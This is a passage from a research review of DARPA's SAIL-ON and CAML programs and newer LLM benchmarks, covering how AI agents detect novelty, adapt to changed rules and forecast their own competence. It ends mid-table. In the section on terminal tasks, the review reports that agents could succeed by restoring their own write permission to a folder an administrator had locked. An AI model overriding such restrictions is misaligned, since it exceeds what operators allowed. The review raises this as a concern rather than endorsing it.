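| Attribute, easy | 90% | 80% | 70.5% | 62.3% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 90% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 20% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 3% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| Representation, medium | 32% | 13% | 78.1% | 50.9% |
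| Representation, hard | 32% | 20% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

How often the agent detected a novelty was only loosely related to how often it won. With hard representation novelties, it correctly reported a change in a third of the trials but won more often than in normal Monopoly. A shuffled board makes little difference to an agent that reads the board afresh before each move. The agent detected nearly half of the hard class novelties, but its win rate fell to 28.9 percent, not much above the 25 percent that four equally good players would each win, probably because the formula had no term for whatever was new.

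The grades did not reliably indicate difficulty either. The agent's win rate rose from easy to hard representation novelties, and medium attribute novelties apparently made the game easier for it. The figures need some caution because the paper does not break them down by individual novelty, and the percentages suggest only about 25 to 30 trials in many rows. The rival's win rate is also 58.448 percent for both easy class and easy representation novelties, which may be a copying error.

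The agent's designers did not know which novelties they would face, but they knew that things like rents, dice and layouts might change, so they made those values adjustable, as engineers of any reliable system would. The result shows how much an agent can gain from good guesses about what may vary. It is weaker evidence of how an agent would do when those guesses are wrong, for which the best evidence is the row for hard class novelties.

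### HYDRA

HYDRA, from the Palo Alto Research Center and Ben-Gurion University, is a more general attempt to repair a model. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes its use in Science Birds, a harder CartPole and the pogo-stick task. HYDRA models each game in PDDL+, a planning language that can describe both the agent's actions and changes that happen without the agent's involvement. In Science Birds, the model represents a bird's flight as a continuous process and its collision with a block as an event. Because these are separate parts of the model, HYDRA can change one without changing the other.

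While it plays, HYDRA monitors what it sees, how the game's state changes and how well it is doing. When these differ enough from what its model predicts, it searches for a change to the model that makes it competent again. Suppose a bird leaves the slingshot at 10 meters per second and an angle of 45 degrees. If gravity is 10 m/s², the bird should land 10 meters away on flat ground, since the distance is speed² / gravity. If it lands after 8.3 meters, HYDRA might try a gravity of 11, which predicts 9.1 meters, and then 12, which predicts 8.3. It would keep the value of 12 and adjust its next shot.

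A weaker slingshot would explain that landing equally well. With normal gravity and a launch speed of 9.1 meters per second, the bird would follow the same path as under stronger gravity, only more slowly. HYDRA could choose the wrong explanation and still hit every pig, so even an agent that repairs an explicit model can succeed without finding out what changed. But an engineer can at least read the repair and check, for example, whether gravity has risen by a fifth, which is much harder to do with the altered weights of a neural network.

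Mohan and colleagues report that HYDRA adapted quickly to "certain types of novelties" after few interactions. The approach has two main drawbacks. No program can solve every PDDL+ planning problem, so designers have to keep the model simple. But they also have to include everything that might change, because a repair can alter only what the model represents. In *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds* (2021), Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues used a similar knowledge-based approach in a crafting task, including cases in which the agent could succeed only by using the novelty. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), a study of agents that work in a computer terminal, cites both systems.

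### People and programs at Angry Birds

The Monopoly results date from 2021, before the program reached its later levels. Publications continued long after its planned end. For example, *Coltrane* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to recognize immediately any change that matters to its task and to characterize it from few observations. But no public table seems to compare the program's agents on rules, goals and events.

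Gamage and colleagues did cover all eight levels in Angry Birds, but they tested general learning programs and agents from an annual Angry Birds competition instead of the planning agents described above. They applied each novelty to five kinds of physical problem, such as rolling an object or making it fall, and compared the agents with 47 adults who had little or no experience of the game. The strongest learning agent overall, DQN Adapt, combined reinforcement learning with a component for adapting to novelty.

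| Novelty | Trials in which people correctly detected it | Tasks people solved after adapting | Tasks DQN Adapt solved after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 100% | 95% | 79% |
| Agents | 95% | 85% | 73% |
| Actions | 90% | 78% | 56% |
| Relations | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| Interactions | 95% | 69% | 75% |
| Rules | 96% | 92% | 1% |
| Goals | 92% | 78% | 45% |
| Events | 97% | 76% | 21% |

The researchers told DQN Adapt when the novelty was introduced and gave it 40 tasks in which to adapt, while people had four. Even with these advantages, it beat people only on interactions, where success required very accurate shots. It failed completely when the slingshot moved to the other side or gravity reversed, because it relied on an aiming tool that calculated trajectories for the normal game. With gravity reversed, an agent that shot at random did best, solving 3 percent of the tasks.

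The test's design makes people's near-perfect detection less impressive. Each participant played ten trials, and every trial switched to a novelty after one to four normal tasks. After each task, participants had to say whether they had noticed anything new. By the third or fourth trial, many must have been expecting a change. The gap in adaptation is better evidence, because people who expect a change still have to work out how to aim when gravity pulls upward.

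### How false alarms improved the scores

Because most trials contained a novelty, an agent could also score well by guessing. If the novelty always arrived in game 31 of a 100-game trial, an agent that ignored the game and raised one alarm at a random point would raise it after the novelty had arrived in 70 percent of trials, for a CDT of 70 percent. In Monopoly, that would have beaten the best agent on six of the nine kinds of novelty.

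Musliner and colleagues saw this with their Science Birds agent. When they removed a detector that raised alarms semi-randomly, false positives fell, but so did CDT. The random shooter in Angry Birds shows the same effect. Its detector was triggered by changes in the success rate, and its results varied so much that the detector went off at arbitrary times. The shooter correctly detected 55 percent of the interaction novelties, compared with 42 and 46 percent for the two best competition agents.

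Other measures make such an agent easier to spot. The random shooter needed about 18 tasks to detect an interaction novelty, while one competition agent needed about 6 and the other 16. A larger share of trials without novelty would help more, because every alarm in them is false. But researchers learn nothing about adaptation from those trials, and they can be slow. The Monopoly testers allowed up to three hours per game, so a single trial could take as long as 300 hours. A reasonable compromise is to report CDT only alongside the false-positive rate, which may matter more for military use because real novelties are rare.

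### From games to a fighter jet

DARPA planned to finish with a military application. In the first phase, a government team would assess possible applications and DARPA would select one. The team would build a novelty generator for it in the second phase and run the final demonstration in the third. Chadwick and colleagues, most of them from Navy laboratories, describe an early version called Scenario Zero. An AI agent controls a simulated fighter jet that has to destroy an enemy ammunition store while avoiding two missile launchers. The agent succeeds when the missiles have their normal, fixed range, but when the range increases, its jet is shot down. It does not recognize the change and keeps sending aircraft, which are shot down in the same way.

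The longer range could be 50, 55 or 60 kilometers, for easy, medium and hard versions. Other novelties included a decoy launcher, a sensor that sends false data, new no-fire zones, and launchers that start hunting the jet instead of defending the store. As in the games, agents would fight a series of battles, and the novelty would appear after one of them and remain for the rest.

An agent scores 1 if it destroys the target in time without losing an aircraft, 0.5 if it gives up the mission without losses, and 0 if it loses an aircraft without destroying the target or runs out of time. The half point gives agents a reason to recognize when a mission is beyond their ability. It also gives retreat the higher expected score whenever the chance of success is below 50 percent. A commander might want a much higher chance before risking a jet on an ammunition store, or accept a lower one if the target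 were about to launch missiles at a city. The rules also do not clearly cover a jet that destroys the store and is then shot down.

Chadwick and colleagues interpret a score of 0.5 as a sign that the agent detected the novelty accurately but understood it only well enough to abort, and a score of 1 as a sign that it characterized the novelty successfully. The scores alone don't establish either conclusion, because an agent that always turns back would score 0.5 every time, and a lucky one could score 1 by flying past a longer-range missile without detecting it. The team also planned to use CDT and the other measures from the games, which would help distinguish these cases.

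It is unclear whether success at games carries over to war. Games let researchers repeat a surprise hundreds of times and know exactly what changed, which no battlefield allows. But simulated worlds are also tidier than real ones. Doctor and colleagues describe an underwater robot whose planning software came from a simulator in which every change in the sensor readings meant a real change in the world. In the open sea, such software keeps finding differences between its sensor readings and its model, so the robot can replan endlessly and drift off course. Engineers had to simplify the sensor data before the software could work. OpenMIND and HYDRA also look for departures from what their models predict, so they could face the same problem outside a game.

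A further difficulty is that an enemy would look for the class of novelty that a particular agent handles worst, whereas the Monopoly tests put the same classes to every agent. Chadwick and colleagues recall NATO's 1999 air campaign against Serbia, when air defenses forced allied aircraft to fly higher than planned, which made targets harder to find. The Serbs also unexpectedly limited the radar emissions of their missile units. They chose these tactics to suit their opponent.

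The paper on Scenario Zero contains no results, and its authors were still working on a richer scenario. Navy researchers and others later reported that their own adaptive agent was effective in a high-fidelity simulator of realistic military situations. There seems to be no public account of how the program's competing agents scored in the final demonstration.

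## Can newer general-purpose agents adapt to rules they have not seen?

The designers of SAIL-ON's planning agents gave them a prewritten model of each game. An agent built on an LLM starts without one but can write its own as it plays. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could work out unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than the typical person who finished them. The evidence is less favorable for SAIL-ON's own problem, in which a familiar setting changes without warning. In a 2026 test of this, the average success rate of seven LLMs fell by 17 to 31 percentage points, depending on the set of tasks. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of Astra.

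### Games without instructions

The main evidence about unfamiliar games comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells, and the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. The game gives no instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and how to win, then use those discoveries on later levels, which add new rules. The designers drew on core knowledge, the theory of infant cognition behind MCS. The games therefore involve objects, simple geometry and physics, and things that pursue goals, but no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

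ARC Prize published 25 games and held back 110, and it uses 55 of those held back to test commercial models. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games is based on this rule, so a typical person might still fail some.

The score depends on how many actions a system needs to complete a level:

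level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level. If that figure is 10, a system that needs 20 actions scores 25 percent and one that needs 100 scores 1 percent. A system that uses fewer actions than the human figure can score slightly more than 100 percent on a level. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a system that completes only the first three as efficiently as people scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40 percent. If it needs twice as many actions on each, it scores 10 percent.

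Squaring the ratio makes trial and error nearly worthless. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains that in a 2025 trial version of the benchmark, a system could take up to 96,000 steps in one game. The two best entries tried as many actions as they could until something worked.

### From 0.5 to 99.9 percent

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent, according to the April revision of ARC Prize's paper. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a new record of 30.16 percent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for Astra, 62.7 and 99.9 percent.

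The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a task and controls the model's input, memory and tools. ARC Prize had at first wanted to keep the harness as minimal as possible. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness using three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of another game, but the score on yet another game stayed at 0. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses add their designers' insight about particular games, and that this insight does not carry over to others.

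In July, OpenAI objected to the official ARC-AGI-3 setup. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8 percent in that setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes keeping the reasoning between moves and condensing old material. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any provider's special settings kept the comparison fair.

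ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
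| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness affected scores more than the amount of reasoning did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9 percent for Astra against 7.8 percent for Sol, mixed the two harnesses. On the same harness, the increase was from 7.8 to 62.7 percent.

The Standard harness is better for ranking models, because every model plays under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter seems more relevant for judging what an agent can do, because it lets the model keep its reasoning between moves, as people do. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's scores rely on "heavy prompt optimization." But ARC Prize's description of the adapter mentions only memory features, not advice about the games.

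With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called this "effectively reaching human parity." Astra may have done better than a typical person, because the baseline excludes everyone who failed to complete a level. This comparison counts only actions. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

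Astra's notes recorded positions, rules and planned moves in its own compact shorthand. In another harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote a program to solve a maze game, added others for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. Astra could add new parts to a model, whereas HYDRA could adjust only the parts its designers had provided.

It is unclear how much practice on similar games helped Astra. ARC Prize believes that developers had trained models on its earlier puzzles, deliberately or not, partly because Gemini 3 used the puzzles' color codes without being given them. ARC-AGI-3's format had been public for months before Astra's test, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported more than a million plays. The hidden games differ from the public ones by design, which makes such practice less useful but still of some value.

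### When a familiar setting changes

ARC-AGI-3 players have to work out their own goal, which SAIL-ON agents did not have to do. But the players know from the start that everything is unfamiliar, so they have good reason to explore. A SAIL-ON agent already had a method that worked and had to notice when it stopped working. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* observes that developers usually assume a game will stay the same during play, even if its rules are unknown. ARC-AGI-3 mostly fits that assumption, although its levels introduce new rules.

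*When Successful Strategies Fail* comes closer to SAIL-ON's problem. It tests agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. The researchers had GPT-5.5 solve ordinary tasks and identify the assumptions behind its solutions, such as having permission to save files in a certain folder. GPT-5.5 then changed the computer's setup so that one assumption no longer held. The instructions and success criteria stayed the same, and nobody told the agents about the change. The researchers kept an altered task only if the old solution failed, an adapted one worked, and GPT-5.5 solved the task in at least one of eight attempts.

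On the largest of three test sets, with 140 pairs of tasks, success rates fell as follows:

| Model | Ordinary tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% |

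On the other two sets, the average fell from 63.6 to 37.6 percent and from 56.2 to 39.8 percent. Performance on ordinary tasks did not reliably predict adaptation. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 before the changes and 13 points worse after them. A thesis, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), suggests something similar about reinforcement learning agents. After 5 million training steps, a door that had opened only with a yellow key began to open only with a blue one. The eleven learning methods' performance before the change did not seem to predict their performance afterward.

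To check whether the altered tasks were simply harder, the researchers also told the agents what had changed, but not how to respond. This recovered about 72 percent of the lost performance on average, so most of the loss came from having to discover the change and work out what it meant.

Agents often noticed that something was wrong but did not adapt. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognized the change in about 80 percent of attempts, but GPT-5.5 then revised its strategy in 77.5 percent of attempts and Grok-4.20 in 47.1 percent. Weaker models more often repeated commands that had already failed. These rates are approximate because GPT-5.5 also judged the transcripts. By contrast, SAIL-ON's best Monopoly agent often won without correctly reporting a change.

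The researchers chose changes that would break a working solution, so the results do not show how often ordinary software updates would cause an agent to fail. The selection also favors GPT-5.5, because it had to be able to solve every altered task. Agents started fresh on each attempt, whereas a SAIL-ON agent could adapt over dozens of games.

The test also rewards some behavior that an operator might not want. If a folder no longer accepts files, for example, an agent can succeed by restoring its own permission to write there, but on a real system an administrator may have locked the folder for a reason. According to the study, an agent can complete a task while violating limits on how it should operate. In a military system, an agent that tries to get around every new restriction could be worse than one that stops.

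### Training, recall or memory?

One explanation for the recent progress is that broad training leaves fewer situations that are new to a model. *When Successful Strategies Fail* offers some support. After training on 8,000 ordinary tasks, a small model, Qwen3-8B, solved 11.1 percent of the altered tasks in the main test set. When the researchers replaced half of the training tasks with altered versions of the other half, it solved 29.5 percent. The number of training tasks was the same, so their variety mattered. But the same software had produced the altered tasks for training and testing, and on a harder set the model improved only from 2.7 to 5.0 percent.

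A more skeptical explanation is that models largely recall methods that work in familiar settings. The drop on altered tasks fits this view, but people also rely on habit. The strongest models also still solved about three-quarters of the altered tasks in the largest set. Rules that contradict experience are a better test. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with hidden rules, including one in which stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Agents played each game five or ten times. On a normalized scale, Claude Opus 5.5's best scores averaged 80.1 and Astra's averaged 76.2.

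Li and colleagues emphasize that the top human players reached 84.3. But that figure counts only the best of 21 to 30 students in each game, while each model's figure averages its runs. The five best students in each game averaged 75.1, less than either model. The models are unlikely to have achieved their scores through recall alone, because the designers invented the rules for the test.

Recall seems to matter more for weaker models. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when everything stayed the same, but by only 2.2 when the characters or layouts changed between attempts and the rules did not. Claude Opus 5's improvement fell less, from 4.1 points per attempt to 3.5. Less successful agents sometimes kept choosing the same menu position after the menu's contents had changed.

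Some early failures on ARC-AGI-3 may have been due more to the grid format than to unfamiliar rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that imitate the logic of ARC-AGI-3 games. The preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 0.40 percent on the original benchmark in March. On the text games, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people. Five games are only a rough check, but the results suggest that the March scores understated the models' ability to discover rules.

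A third explanation is that agents adapt through the memory and tools they use while they play. In Learn2Play Bench, the same model, Opus 5, scored differently depending on its setup. When it had no record of earlier attempts, its best scores averaged 53.4, and its later attempts were slightly worse than its first ones. The average rose to 60.9 with full transcripts and to 81.8 in Claude Code, a harness that Anthropic designed for its models.

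Memory can also mislead an agent. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one system wrote itself a rule after a single failure that ruled out many other combinations, including one that would have worked. Full transcripts at least preserve the evidence an agent needs to correct such a rule.

Harness developers report even larger gains. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 100 percent on the public games for Tycho, a system that writes and tests a program to represent each game. But developers report these scores themselves, and the public games are easier than the hidden ones. ARC Prize has released a program that also scores 100 percent on the public games by replaying human moves.

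Memory and tools are probably necessary for most of this adaptation, but they don't explain the differences between models. In the same harness, Opus 5.5 scored 80.1 on Learn2Play Bench and GPT-5 Mini scored 34.0. Training seems to determine how well a model uses its record of past attempts to form and test ideas about the rules.

### Getting better at surprises

In 2024 Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues, who had worked on open-world novelty, reviewed what remained to be done in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*. They called for machines that can detect, characterize and adapt to structurally unexpected changes. They argued that a fully developed system should be antifragile, meaning that it gets better at handling adverse events after experiencing them, as an immune system does.

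Astra's results show that a machine can now characterize a new world in detail, at least when that world is a small game with fixed rules. ARC Prize cautions that its games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and none of the tests above involved a physical robot. In the terminal tasks, unexpected changes still caused large losses, so the models tested there were not yet robust, let alone antifragile.

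The training experiment with Qwen3-8B comes closest to antifragility, because practice with some changes made the model better at handling others. But engineers had to retrain the model, and SAIL-ON's Monopoly tests did not allow retraining once a novelty had appeared. The agents in Learn2Play Bench improved without retraining, but mostly by learning the rules of one game. A direct test of antifragility would give an agent a series of unrelated changes and check whether it handled the tenth better than the first.

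## How did CAML systems estimate and report their own competence?

Unlike the tests of adaptation, CAML called for agents to forecast their own success. Some systems simulated a task before starting it, some searched records of their own behavior for informative moments, and some learned which parts of an image were likely to mislead them. Several forecast their performance fairly well in conditions similar to those in their training. One physical robot using such forecasts completed all 20 of its trips around a building, while a simpler robot completed 16. Operators need forecasts most in unfamiliar conditions, but the forecasts were less reliable there.

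### What DARPA asked for

The CAML announcement of February 2019 had four technical areas, which Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* lists:

- Self-knowledge of experience: discovering which conditions the system has met and keeping a memory of them.
- Self-knowledge of strategies: sorting the system's behavior into general patterns and identifying what controls it.
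- Competency-aware learning: combining the two in a framework that produces statements people can understand.
- Demonstrations on military platforms.

For example, a delivery drone might have logged 500 flights, only 12 of them in fog, and tend to follow roads when visibility is poor. It could then report a 70 percent chance of delivering a package in tonight's fog, add that it has rarely flown in fog, and predict that it will follow the road. An operator who knows of power lines along that road could send another drone.

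Teams would start with machine learning systems they chose themselves, and the fourth-year demonstrations would use government systems. According to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks proposals for CAML program*, methods had to work for a broad class of systems, and DARPA would evaluate the accuracy of a machine's report, not how people perceived it. That made the program easier to score, but an accurate report may still not help its reader. Neither summary of the announcement mentions numerical targets like those DARPA set for MCS.

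### Simulating the task first

Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder began working on "machine self-confidence" before CAML. Engineers calculate how far a structure is from its limits, and *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to decisions. Its framework has five factors: the expected outcome, the quality of the agent's planning method, the quality of its model of the world, the match between its goals and the user's intentions, and its past experience. The paper gives detailed calculations for only the first two.

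To assess the expected outcome, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. The user sets a target, the lowest acceptable result.
2. The agent simulates the task many times using its model of the world.
3. It adds up the amounts by which results beat the target (gains) and the amounts by which they miss it (shortfalls).
4. It divides the gains by the shortfalls.

Suppose ten simulated deliveries earn 8, 9, 7, 10, 2, 1, 9, 8, 3 and 8 points, and the target is 5. Seven deliveries beat the target by a total of 24 points, and three miss it by a total of 9, so the ratio is about 2.7. Unlike a success rate, the ratio reflects the size of a failure. If the delivery that earned 1 point had instead lost 19, the robot would still meet its target in seven deliveries out of ten, but the shortfalls would total 29 points and the ratio would fall to about 0.8.

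Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, converted the ratio to a scale from −1 to 1 and then to one of five confidence labels, from "very bad" to "very good". The formula printed in their paper seems to contain an error, because it does not convert an even ratio to zero, the middle of the "fair" range. The formula (gains − shortfalls) / (gains + shortfalls) does, and it gives 0.45 in the example, which is "good" on their scale.

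A robot outside a laboratory usually has no exact model of its world, so it has to learn one. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, trained a neural network to predict the results of an agent's actions, using records of the agent acting at random. The network then forecast entire attempts at a task from only a starting state, with the agent's planner choosing the actions. From 100 such forecasts, the researchers derived statements such as 83 percent confidence that a ball would reach its target within 15 seconds. CAML probably funded this work. The paper acknowledges DARPA contract HR001120C0032, and G2Xchange lists the contract with the next number as a CAML award.

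Acharya and colleagues tested the forecasts on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and pushing a ball to a target with a jointed arm. They used the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A forecast of an 83 percent chance of success counts as 0.03 in the average if the agent succeeds and 0.69 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and a system that always forecasts 50 percent scores 0.25.

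| Condition | Learned world model | Simpler probabilistic network | Network with a single forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, no noise | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| Pole, noisy controls | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
| Ball, no noise | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| Ball, noisy controls | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Ball, hidden changes in the arm's strength | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |

The network in the last column can forecast only certain success or certain failure, so its score is the share of its forecasts that were wrong, which was nearly half with the noisy pole. The world model did best in every row, but its scores are harder to judge in absolute terms. For example, if the arm succeeded 90 percent of the time, always forecasting a 90 percent chance of success would score 0.09 without any simulation.

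### Measuring calibration

Acharya and colleagues also plotted the forecasts for the ball task against how often the arm succeeded. The world model came closest to perfect calibration, though it did not reach it. Researchers often reduce such a plot to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort forecasts into groups of similar confidence, measure the gap between confidence and success in each group, and average the gaps according to the size of the groups:

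ECE = sum over groups of (share of forecasts in group × |average confidence − success rate|)

Suppose a robot forecasts a 90 percent chance of success on 50 tasks and completes 40 of them, or 80 percent. On another 50 tasks it forecasts 20 percent and completes 15, or 30 percent. The gap between forecast and result is 10 points in each group, so the robot's ECE is 10 points. If every judgment by the Air Force target-recognition program had a confidence near 90 percent, the program's ECE on the new sensor's data would have been about 65 points.

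Forecasts can have a low ECE without being useful. The robot in the example completes 55 of its 100 tasks, so if it forecast 55 percent every time, its ECE would be zero, but the operator couldn't tell the easy tasks from the hard ones. The Brier score is worse for the constant forecast (0.248) than for the original forecasts (0.195), so it makes sense to report both measures.

### When the world model is out of date

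Suppose a landslide has blocked the delivery robot's usual road, and the detour lowers every result by 4 points. The gains in the earlier example shrink to 1 and the shortfalls grow to 26, so the ratio is 0.04. But the robot's model does not include the landslide, so the robot still reports 2.7. Running more simulations with that model would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

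In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023), which acknowledges the same DARPA contract, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir let the robot revise its report during the task. The robot stores what it expects to observe at each step. It then calculates a surprise index, the total probability of all observations less likely than the one it makes. For example, it might expect to see no craters with a probability of 70 percent, one with 20 percent, two with 7 percent and three with 3 percent. The index is then 10 percent if it sees one crater and 3 percent if it sees two. When the index is below the researchers' threshold of 5 percent, the robot simulates the rest of the task again from where it is and reports its new confidence.

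In a simulated test, a robot chose among three delivery points and had to avoid craters and dust. After the robot had taken ten steps, the researchers moved these obstacles without updating its map. Over 100 attempts per method, the robot that reassessed its competence made significantly more deliveries than one that relied on its first report or one that chose at random. When the obstacles did not move, reassessment made no difference. In another test, the robot's confidence fell when the researchers added obstacles and rose when they removed them.

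The test suited the method well. The robot's model matched the simulated world exactly except for the unknown obstacles, and the robot monitored the same things the researchers changed, the numbers of craters and dust zones in view. If its steering had begun to fail instead, those numbers might not have triggered a reassessment, and a new simulation would still have assumed that the steering worked.

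### Revealing moments in an agent's behavior

SRI International, one of four companies with CAML contracts, tried to describe an agent's abilities instead of calculating its chance of success. Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IxDRL*, recorded a trained agent's choices and internal estimates over 1,000 runs. For each step they computed up to seven measures, each on a scale from −1 to 1:

- Value: how promising the situation is.
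- Confidence: how strongly the agent prefers one action.
- Goal conduciveness: whether its prospects are improving.
- Incongruity: whether a reward differs from what the agent expected.
- Riskiness: how much the choice of action matters.
- Stochasticity: how random the results of an action are.
- Familiarity: how closely several learned models agree about what comes next.

Confidence, for example, is 1 minus twice the entropy of the agent's choice. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread across the possible actions, and is scaled here to a maximum of 1. An agent that gives four actions equal probabilities has a confidence of −1. If it gives one action 97 percent and the others 1 percent each, its confidence is 0.76.

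Sequeira and Gervasio then grouped similar runs and picked out moments when a measure was far from normal. A separate model estimated which features of the scene had contributed most to that measure. In a combat scenario in the strategy game StarCraft II, an agent that was usually confident about using its aircraft suddenly lost confidence. The analysis linked the drop to the aircraft turning away from the main target while the ground units attacked enemy troops. A designer could then retrain the agent to keep its ground units out of such fights.

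The method also found meaningful groups without using game scores. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, one group contained 70 runs in which the agent cleared the sides of the wall and bounced the ball along the top. Another contained runs in which the agent lost its last lives with few bricks left. People still had to watch videos to learn what each group represented. The researchers chose five groups, although 14 was the best number by their statistical criterion.

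The measures are more useful to a designer looking for weaknesses than to an operator trying to predict whether the agent will succeed. A simulated one-legged robot performed very well but had an average confidence of −0.8, partly because its controls make little difference while it is in the air. The combat agent had an average confidence near zero and destroyed its main target in 36 percent of runs. Familiarity, the measure most relevant to novelty, was available only for the one-legged robot, because only its learning method produced several models to compare.

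### Learning where perception fails

A robot with a sound plan can still fail if it misinterprets its camera images. In introspective perception, a network learns to predict the errors of the robot's vision system. Daftry, Zeng and colleagues introduced the idea before CAML in *Introspective Perception* (2016), where they argued that learning to predict errors directly from images works better than relying on a classifier's own uncertainty.

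UT Austin's *New DARPA Project on Competency-Aware Machine Learning* announced that the university would study how robots can build competency models of their perception. Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2021), in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, a DARPA-funded project from that university and others, used such predictions to choose a robot's route. The robot estimated distances by comparing images from two cameras, and had trouble with reflective surfaces and obstacles without texture. The system works as follows:

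1. During training, a depth camera supplies the correct distances. A network learns which patches of an image lead to errors, so nobody has to label them.
2. A second model learns which of those patches tend to precede a navigation failure, and how serious the failure is.
3. In a new building, the robot starts with a low estimate of the risk on every path and updates it from what its cameras show and from any failures.
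4. The planner chooses the route with the lowest expected time, including the time lost to failures.

If a 60-second route has a 20 percent chance of a failure that adds 100 seconds, its expected time is 80 seconds, so the robot would take a safe 75-second route instead.

Learning in two stages helps because serious failures are rare, while every training image provides examples of correct and incorrect distances. A network that learned to predict failures directly from images did about as well as the two-stage system in the simulated training environment but much worse in a new one.

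In simulation, the two-stage system correctly predicted more than 70 percent of both serious and minor failures. It mostly missed those whose causes looked very different from its training examples. Rabiee and colleagues also compared it with a planner that keeps count of past failures on each path:

| Setting | Tasks | Completed with introspective perception | Completed by counting past failures |
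|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot, maze | 11 | 100% | 73% |
| Real robot, whole floor of a building | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Simulated city | 100 | 97% | 83% |

The planner that counts failures can avoid a place only after it has failed there. The robot experiments are small, with a difference of only seven tasks out of 31, but the difference was in the same direction in simulation.

The system may become overconfident in its predictions because it treats each look at a path as independent evidence. If it starts with a 1 percent risk and the predictor gives 60 percent on each of two looks, its estimate rises to 99.6 percent. But if a harmless poster caused a wrong prediction on the first look, it will probably cause another on the second, and the robot may avoid a safe corridor.

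### BAE's monitoring system

BAE Systems developed MindfuL with MIT to monitor another machine learning system. Its first release could detect when the monitored system entered an environment outside its training, according to Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software*. In *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, Planer and Sierchio (2022) describe CAML-funded work on a network that estimates distances to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car. They generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow and darkness, and trained the network on half of them.

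The monitoring system sorts the images into conditions and the network's internal activity into patterns, which BAE calls strategies. If dark images usually produce one pattern and sunny images another, the sunny pattern in a dark scene is a sign that the network is handling the image badly. BAE reported these results from CAML's second year:

| Measure | What it assesses | Result |
|---|---|---|
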